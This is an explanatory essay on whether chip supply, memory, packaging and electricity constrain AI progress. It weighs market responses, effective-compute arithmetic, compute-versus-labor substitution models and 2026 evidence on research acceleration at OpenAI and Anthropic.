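# Energy and Compute as Limits on AI Progress, and What Markets Can Do About Them

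## What does it mean for compute or energy to be a bottleneck?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers and run on a large, steady supply of electricity. In recent years, demand for chips and for data centers with the power to run them has exceeded supply, and many people in the industry have concluded that these physical inputs determine how fast AI improves.

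In its strongest form, the claim is that AI can advance no faster than builders finish chip factories, power plants and power lines, however much money developers have. The reasoning is that models become predictably more capable as developers train them with more compute and energy, but neither input can grow as fast as developers want. The AI developer Anthropic described this predictable improvement in a 2025 report, which estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. People who make the bottleneck claim disagree about which input matters most. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) collects similar remarks from Sam Altman of OpenAI,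 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, instead calls chips the most important physical input to AI.

The opposing view is that a shortage raises prices, which makes it profitable to build more or to use inferior substitutes. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, applied this argument to electricity in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but Patel listed converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries as alternatives. All of these cost more or work less well, but he expected buyers to use them anyway. He was less optimistic about chips, whose supply chain is far harder to expand. Both views may therefore be right,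 but about different inputs and over different periods.

### From silicon wafer to model output

According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 millimeters across. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few others design AI chips. The most common type is the GPU, though people often use the term loosely to include rivals such as Google's TPU. Nearly all the designers send their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC, whose factories (fabs) are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

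Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one chip in a step called advanced packaging. Patel estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 61,000 processor wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.

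A finished chip still needs a data center. Epoch AI counts networking, cooling, power delivery, the building and the land as costs on top of the chip. Some data centers belong to hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and others to neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs.

Power capacity is the rate at which a site can draw electricity, measured in gigawatts (GW), and energy is the amount it uses over time, measured in terawatt-hours. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and AI data centers worldwide had reached about 30 GW of capacity by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Most sites get their electricity from the grid. Before a new power plant or large user can join the grid, it must go through interconnection, a process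 of study, approval and construction. Some sites rely on on-site generation, meaning power plants on the data center's side of the utility meter.

AI developers use compute mainly for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs it for users or software agents. Analysts measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They add up the capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

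A bottleneck is the input in this chain whose shortage currently limits output, so adding more of the other inputs would increase output only slightly. An input's cost is a poor guide to whether it is the bottleneck. Patel estimated that the EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt's worth of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center for those chips costs about $50 billion.

### Expensive, slow to arrive, or unavailable

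People call an input a "bottleneck" when it is expensive, when it takes a long time to arrive, or when nobody will sell it to them. These three problems affect AI quite differently.

Higher electricity prices alone do not do much to slow AI down, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. Patel put the full cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. Doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50. At the time, some AI labs were signing two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for the same chip, so another ten cents would hardly have deterred them. Higher electricity prices do take money from AI companies, and from other customers on the same grid who may be much less able to afford them.

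Delay is harder to overcome with money. Lead time, the gap between ordering new capacity and being able to use it, varies enormously along the supply chain. Patel put it at two to three years for a fab and less than a year for a data center, with Amazon finishing some in eight months. Grid connections can take longer than either. According to Works in Progress, the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for interconnection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Companies can sometimes pay to avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they have no comparable way to avoid the wait for a fab. When xAI's data center in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site.

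Buyers cannot get some inputs at all. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC in late 2025 for many more chips for 2026 and learned that TSMC had sold out, with perhaps 5 to 10% more to be found. Patel said he pieced this account together from supply-chain data. Chinese developers face tighter limits because American export controls restrict their access to the best foreign chips and to the machines for making their own. CEPA's *Compute AI bubble or bottleneck* cites an American official's mid-2025 estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a fraction of what Chinese customers wanted.

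"At any price" needs qualifying, because TSMC rationed its capacity by commitment instead of by price. Patel said TSMC had held its prices steady and liked to serve customers with stable businesses first. It gave Nvidia most of its capacity on the 3-nanometer process, which the latest AI chips use, partly because Nvidia had placed binding orders earlier than Google or Amazon. If TSMC had taken bids, a higher bid might have won Google some of the capacity that went to Nvidia, but it would not have produced many more chips in 2026.

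### How supply responds to price

Economists describe that response with the elasticity of supply, the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by 1%:

elasticity of supply = % change in quantity supplied ÷ % change in price

The number means nothing without a period attached. Suppose the price of memory doubles and stays there. If manufacturers ship 2% more within three months, the elasticity over three months is 0.02. If they ship 150% more after four years, the elasticity over four years is 1.5. (These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of industries that need big factories.)

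Over months, a producer can increase output only by working its existing plant harder, and in 2026 there was little spare capacity left. In late August, Nvidia said that its customers' forecasts implied its revenue could double in the following year, but that it expected growth of about 70% because its suppliers could not make enough (Martin 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). Memory was the main shortage, and its price had risen more than Nvidia expected and was still climbing. Buyers face such increases when the elasticity of supply is near zero, because extra demand then raises the price a great deal but barely increases the quantity.

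Short-run elasticity was higher earlier in the boom, when chipmakers could shift production from phones and personal computers to AI. Patel argued that this source of extra supply had run out by March 2026 because most of the capacity that other industries could spare had already moved to AI.

Electricity behaves similarly from hour to hour. Grid operators call on the cheapest available plants first, then on more expensive ones. *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), puts the average running cost of American generating units in 2025 at about $31 per megawatt-hour for coal, $47 for gas and $356 for oil. A new data center mostly causes cheap plants to run more if they are idle, but it can push the price up sharply if they are already busy.

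Over years, companies can respond to a shortage by building more capacity. Works in Progress describes an example in Texas, where peak solar output grew from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. Midday power became cheap relative to power at the most expensive hour, so companies could profit by storing electricity for a few hours. As developers responded, grid battery capacity in the state grew from almost nothing in 2020 to 8.6 GW by October 2025. Texas is a favorable case because batteries come out of factories ready to install and the state's grid operator connects new projects faster than any other in America. Chip supply has also expanded quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, though better designs account for part of that.

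How many years supply takes to grow depends on the input. ASML could make about 70 EUV machines a year in early 2026, and Patel expected a little over 100 a year by 2030 even if its suppliers expanded aggressively. The machines last, so the world's stock of them could still more than double. High prices increase supply only if investors expect them to last. A company that builds a factory cares about the price when the factory opens, and chip manufacturers have been through enough busts to distrust a boom.

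### Why relieving one shortage exposes the next

A very small model captures most of what people mean by a bottleneck. Measure chips by the power they would draw with their servers running, measure sites by the power they can deliver, and assume that each gigawatt of chips needs a gigawatt of powered site:

output = min(chips, powered sites)

With 10 GW of chips and 8 GW of sites, 8 GW of chips run and 2 GW sit in boxes.

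| Case | Chips (GW) | Powered sites (GW) | Output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 25% more chips | 12.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 25% more sites | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% more sites | 10 | 12 | 10 |

Having a quarter more chips would add no usable capacity, while having a quarter more sites would add 2 GW. At that point the sites would match the chips, and another 2 GW of sites would stand empty because there would be no chips to fill them. An undated teaching page from Stanford applies the same rule to chips, memory, energy and networks, and notes that suppliers of the scarcest layer can charge the most. The page takes the idea from Liebig's law of the minimum, the agricultural rule that the scarcest nutrient limits the crop.

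In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft was in the situation described in the table's first row. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was no longer short of chips but of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. More chips would have gone into storage. According to Patel, the industry's main shortage had been advanced packaging a few years before, then power and data centers, and by March 2026 it was moving back to chips. A correct statement about what limits AI can therefore be out of date within a year.

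The model treats a gigawatt of chips as a fixed amount of computing, but newer chips do more with the same electricity. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020. A company that is short of power but not of chips can therefore get more computing from the same site by replacing its old chips with new ones.

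### Dividing up supply and adding to it

Companies can also have mismatches that the totals don't show. Microsoft had chips without sites, while Google, by Patel's account, had data centers it could not fill with its own TPUs, so it bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for them. Suppose the 10 GW of chips and 8 GW of sites from the example are split between two firms. The first has 6 GW of chips and 3 GW of sites, so it can run 3 GW. The second has 4 GW of chips and 5 GW of sites, so it can run 4 GW. Together they run 7 GW, although the totals would allow 8. If the first firm sells or rents 1 GW of chips to the second, they can run 8 GW without building anything. Getting to 9 GW would require building another site, because further trade between the two firms would not increase output.

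Markets can allocate existing supply better and induce new supply, but arguments for freeing them up often fail to distinguish the two. How much better allocation could achieve depends on how badly the present arrangements work. Grid interconnection is a promising place to improve allocation. American grid operators mostly study connection requests in order of arrival and charge little for a place in line, so developers file speculative and duplicate requests. Works in Progress reports that applicants withdrew 72% of the requests made since 2000. In Texas, data center requests stood at 143.5 GW in October 2025, while the record demand for the whole grid was 85.9 GW. The magazine proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, arguing that developers know better than any official whether their projects will go ahead and would bid accordingly. An auction would let serious projects connect sooner,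 though it would not build new power lines.

For frontier labs, the allocation of compute could matter more than the totals suggest. The title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates that they use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could in principle grow a good deal by outbidding other users. Some of this was already happening in early 2026. Labs told Albergotti that they feared they had bought too little compute (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026), and Patel described labs taking over older chips as other customers' contracts ran out. This may speed up frontier training, but it leaves less compute for other users.

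A single payment can both expand supply and reserve it for one buyer. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia was committing billions of dollars to suppliers of chip substrates, packaging and testing, for capacity due to arrive from 2027 through 2028. Some of that money will pay for production lines that wary suppliers would otherwise have delayed, while some will only ensure that the output goes to Nvidia rather than its rivals. The pace of AI as a whole depends on the new lines, but outsiders can't easily tell how many of them the suppliers would have built anyway.

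## How much does AI progress depend on more compute?

A shortage of chips or electricity slows AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on more compute. Developers use compute to train bigger models, to train models for longer, and to test which methods and data work best. Increasingly, they also run existing models as agents that write code and plan experiments, so some inference compute is now used for work that human researchers used to do.

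Final training runs, the ones that produce released models, account for a small part of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share spent on final training runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

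These shares are rough. Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' total spending from their filings, but estimated the cost of each training run from its estimated number of operations, an assumed rate of chip use and an assumed rental price. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models, whose cost is especially uncertain. The shares also measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

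Even so, a lab short of compute has some freedom to protect its biggest run. On the 2024 figures, OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs by cutting everything else by about 11%. The cuts would have hurt later progress, because OpenAI would have tested fewer ideas for the next model.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's inference capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the same chips grew 2.6-fold. Counting FLOP therefore understates how much more agent work the new chips can do.

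### Effective compute

Better algorithms work like extra chips. They allow a developer to reach the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. Forecasters combine the two sources of growth into one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from better algorithms

Suppose physical compute grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, meaning that each year a developer needs a third as much compute to match the previous year's result. Effective compute then grows 3.3 × 3 = 9.9-fold a year. If physical compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, effective compute grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold.

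If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 9.9-fold, its growth is about 12% slower when measured by natural logarithms (2.01 instead of 2.29). Logarithms give a fairer comparison than the drop of about a quarter in the multiples themselves, because model performance tends to improve by a similar step each time compute grows by the same multiple. At the slower rate, effective compute would take 3.4 years instead of 3.0 to grow a thousandfold, a delay of five months.

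The 3-fold rate for algorithms is only an illustration, and the real rate is hard to measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure it with small models. (This is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.) They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This estimate covers only public methods, small models and the first stage of training, so the leading labs may well have done better.

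The faster algorithms improve, the less a slowdown in compute matters. The same fall in compute growth would slow the growth of effective compute by 15% if algorithms improved 2-fold a year, and by 8% if they improved 10-fold.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and a slowdown in chip supply would let them run fewer. The table shows what happens if half of algorithmic growth, measured in logarithms, comes from growth in experiment compute, and if all of it does.

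| Case | Compute growth | Algorithm growth | Effective compute growth | Slowdown | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.3× | 3.0× | 9.9× | – | 3.0 |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 2.5× | 3.0× | 7.5× | 12% | 3.4 |
| Half of algorithmic growth needs compute | 2.5× | 2.6× | 6.6× | 18% | 3.7 |
| All of it needs compute | 2.5× | 2.3× | 5.8× | 23% | 3.9 |

In the last case the slowdown is almost twice as large as in the simple calculation, and the thousandfold increase arrives 11 months late. In practice the effect would build up gradually, because researchers could still use ideas from earlier experiments.

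Algorithmic progress also depends on compute because some algorithms give most of their benefit only at large scale. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a new model design saves 10% on a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, developers would never get most of that gain. Similarly, Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by stopping large training runs from breaking down, which let developers use more compute. Davidson expects scale dependence to be a small problem for forecasts based on the labs' own measurements, because the labs probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and the scale of training changes little in that time.

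If growth in the world's supply of AI compute slowed, the leading labs could still outgrow it for some years by taking a larger share, though the industry as a whole could not. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started from 25% and grew 3.3-fold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need about five years to take all of it. Their spending has been growing at about the 3.3-fold pace. Epoch AI puts the growth in compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3-fold for OpenAI.

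### Compute versus research labor

AI progress depends less on more compute if researchers' effort can substitute for computing power. With fewer chips, researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones, rather than try many ideas and keep whatever works. If this substitution is easy, a large supply of AI researchers could keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, the AI researchers would spend their time waiting for experimental results.

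Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is research compute, L is research labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. As σ falls toward zero, the formula approaches the same minimum rule that applied to chips and powered sites.

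The next table shows how much research increases when a lab gets 10 or 100 times as much labor but the same amount of compute, with equal weight on both inputs.

| σ | Research with 10× labor | Research with 100× labor |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× |

Adding researchers can at most double the lab's research if σ is 0.5, but can increase it without limit if σ is 1 or above.

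Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this function to ask whether AI could improve itself explosively without more chips. In their model, the labor supply is the human staff plus as many AI researchers as the lab's inference compute can run. Better algorithms allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. Algorithm quality, A, grows according to

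rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ to be greater than 1 by itself. A fixed human staff with fixed compute could then also produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

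To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined compute and staff as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each covered one company in one year. They got two very different estimates, depending on what they assumed researchers need from compute.

In the first version, researchers need raw computing power. Its price fell sharply relative to wages over the decade, and labs increased compute per employee by a larger factor than the relative price fell. This gives σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are easy to substitute for each other. In the second version, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because the largest training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments,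 as one would expect if extra staff could not replace them. This gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first, but if raw compute were the correct input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. The second version has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run never changes. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that the real split between research and final training runs varies a good deal, since MiniMax's share for final runs was more than twice OpenAI's.

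Whitfill was still undecided a year later. In a July 2026 note for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, he and Tom Cunningham wrote that data, training compute, inference compute or experiments might cut an acceleration short, but they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Human labor could run short too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets aside shortages of training and experimental compute and divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. The two kinds of task are complements, so the human tasks limit total research output even when AI does the others very cheaply. A more capable model does more research per unit of compute and takes over some of the tasks that previously needed people.

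### Faster progress in 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released data that bear on this dispute. OpenAI's data cover pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki proposed that labs use this measure to set common limits on how fast they advance.

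*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyzes results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss (measured as log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With steady growth in compute, the decline would normally slow down, because under standard scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

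The speed-up could still have a lot to do with compute. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of underused compute all at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If gw is right, the rapid fall in loss came largely from catching up and will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

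The measure itself may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts that it is.

Mowshowitz also concludes from the earlier, flat part of the curve that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. The two models had similar pretraining loss, although almost three years separated them. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the difference came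 from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not account for this stage.

One estimate of how much models can improve without better pretraining comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which compared models with downloadable weights at equal pretraining loss. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75%). Reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use a great deal of compute, so this does not mean that half of progress is free of compute. But a lab that cannot afford a bigger pretraining run can still improve its models by using compute in these other ways.

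More direct evidence on the role of AI labor comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

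The size of the acceleration is much less certain than "twice as fast" implies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. The central estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

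Reinforcement learning is a rival explanation here too. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had its own in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, in which case its acceleration would be due more to that change and the compute behind it than to AI doing research.

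Even if METR is right about the cause, AI assistance still depends on compute, because the agents that write Anthropic's code run on inference chips. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says this trend could lead to a system that designs its own successor, but only "given enough compute".

A doubling of speed would also be weak evidence about σ. In another July 2026 note, METR (2026) considers what follows if Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of their time, a Cobb-Douglas calculation gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much output per researcher. With compute fixed and equal weights, the production function above then gives a 1.5-fold increase in total research when σ is 0.5 and a 1.8-fold increase when σ is 2. Those results are too close to tell apart in noisy data, although the same two values of σ give 2-fold and 30-fold increases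 when labor grows a hundredfold. The acceleration is evidence against σ being near zero, where extra labor would add nothing, but it is little evidence about whether compute would become the limit later.

### Getting more from each experiment

AI might also make compute less of a constraint by choosing better experiments. A researcher with good judgment drops weak ideas before testing them and learns more from each test. If AI models had the same judgment, a lab could get more research done with the same chips.

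Whitfill and Wu's second version has a place for this effect. They calculate the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

where x is the gain from learning about large models by testing small ones. If researchers can rely on experiments a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treated x as fixed, but a model that gets the same information from fewer or smaller experiments raises it. Suppose that AI halved the compute it takes to learn the same thing. Even with σ at zero, a lab that was short of experiments could then do up to twice as much research on the same chips. The compute bottleneck would still exist, but it would bind at a higher level of output.

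These savings are limited because researchers can learn only so much from each experiment. Small experiments might also fail to reveal algorithms that help only at large scale.

### Does adoption set the pace instead?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how soon AI affects the world. This suggests that the debate over compute is about the wrong constraint. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But a hospital with a better model still has to decide who checks the model's work, who is liable for mistakes and which jobs to reorganize, and more chips would not speed up those decisions much. The three researchers also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended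 tasks, and most jobs include many open-ended tasks.

Their opponents can reply that AI research needs very little of this kind of change. An AI lab can use a new model on the day training finishes, its users are experts, and they can check much of the output by running it. If AI research speeds up, capabilities will improve even if hospitals are slow to reorganize. More capable models may then be easier to adopt, because a company has to change less to use an agent that can work with its existing software and procedures. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this argument, and so does the market for inference. Slow adoption would have left capacity unused, but in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

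The reply is more convincing about AI's capabilities than about its effects. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan already expect AI to do well. High token use shows that organizations are trying to use AI, but not that it has changed what they produce. So compute could limit how quickly models improve, but how quickly people benefit could still depend on organizations.

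The limits on compute and adoption are also linked through the labs' finances. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their compute faster than the rest of the world because their revenue and funding have grown rapidly. Much of that revenue comes from organizations that have already adopted AI, so if adoption stalled, the labs would find it harder to pay for the next generation of chips.

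## What limits the supply of AI chips?

Making more AI chips requires expanding several kinds of factory, and the scarcest input has changed over time. Advanced packaging was scarcest in late 2024 and early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory was scarcest for the rest of 2025. By autumn 2026, memory, packaging and the most advanced processor wafers were all in short supply.

The best public data on these shortages are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and two shorter analyses by the same group. Epoch AI estimated how much of each component went to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, the four leading American designers of AI chips.

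| Component | Main suppliers | Share of 2025 supply used by the four designers | Share of chip component cost, late 2025 | Time to build new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | About 12% | 13% | Two to three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | 63% | Several years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% | 15% | About three years to full output |

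### Processor wafers, packaging and memory

Processor wafers were the easiest of the three to get in 2024 and 2025. Most of TSMC's advanced wafers went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment, so AI chip designers could get more by outbidding other customers. According to Epoch AI's figures, the designers would have needed about 14% of those customers' advanced wafers to double their own supply in 2025.

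Outbidding was much less useful for packaging and memory. If the four designers already used 90% of the supply, buying out every other customer would have given them only 11% more. (Epoch AI's explorer puts their share of packaging at 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded, which would raise that limit to 25% at most.)

The leading AI chips use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS, which places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. In late 2024, the four designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC almost doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025, and the shortage eased for a while. But on July 16, 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, again described supply as very tight (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Part of the reason is chip design, since larger packages with more memory take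 longer to process and test (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026, *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása*).

Processor wafers have become harder to get too. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, so AI now takes a larger share of the most advanced wafers, and AI chip companies have fewer other customers to outbid. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that capacity was short on both of TSMC's newest processes.

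Memory became the main constraint in 2025, partly because newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. American export controls cut off Chinese buyers at the end of 2024, but American demand soon absorbed the memory they would have bought.

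Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The later figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in the cost estimates all push it the same way. Memory could make up a high share of cost without being scarce, so suppliers' order books are better evidence of a shortage. All three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that SK Hynix had stopped taking new orders for its main products. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the mismatch between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry.

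High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, cars and computers, so memory makers can produce more of it by making less of other DRAM. CSIS cites a projection that data centers will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. In June, American industries including carmakers, retailers and medical device companies asked the Trump administration to act on the resulting shortages. AI companies are paying more as well. Microsoft's $190 billion forecast for capital spending in its 2026 fiscal year included about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to Epoch AI.

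After packaging, manufacturers mount the chips on boards, build the boards into servers and connect the servers with high-speed networks. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of the assembly, while Nvidia, Broadcom and Arista are major suppliers of networking equipment. Assembly lines don't need the cleanrooms or lithography machines of a chip factory, so they are usually quicker to add. But the analyst firm Futurum Group lists slow growth in assembly as one of the limits on AI compute. We have less evidence about this part of the supply chain than about the others because Epoch AI's component data cover only the chip itself.

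Chips also take months to make, even in existing factories. TSMC fabricates the processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and it is packaged about eight weeks before shipping. An emergency order for wafers therefore can't increase the supply of chips for about four months.

### How fast supply is growing

Despite these shortages, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was expanding production of the H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter. The computing power of Google's chip shipments was growing faster. Its manufacturing partner Broadcom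 shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI.

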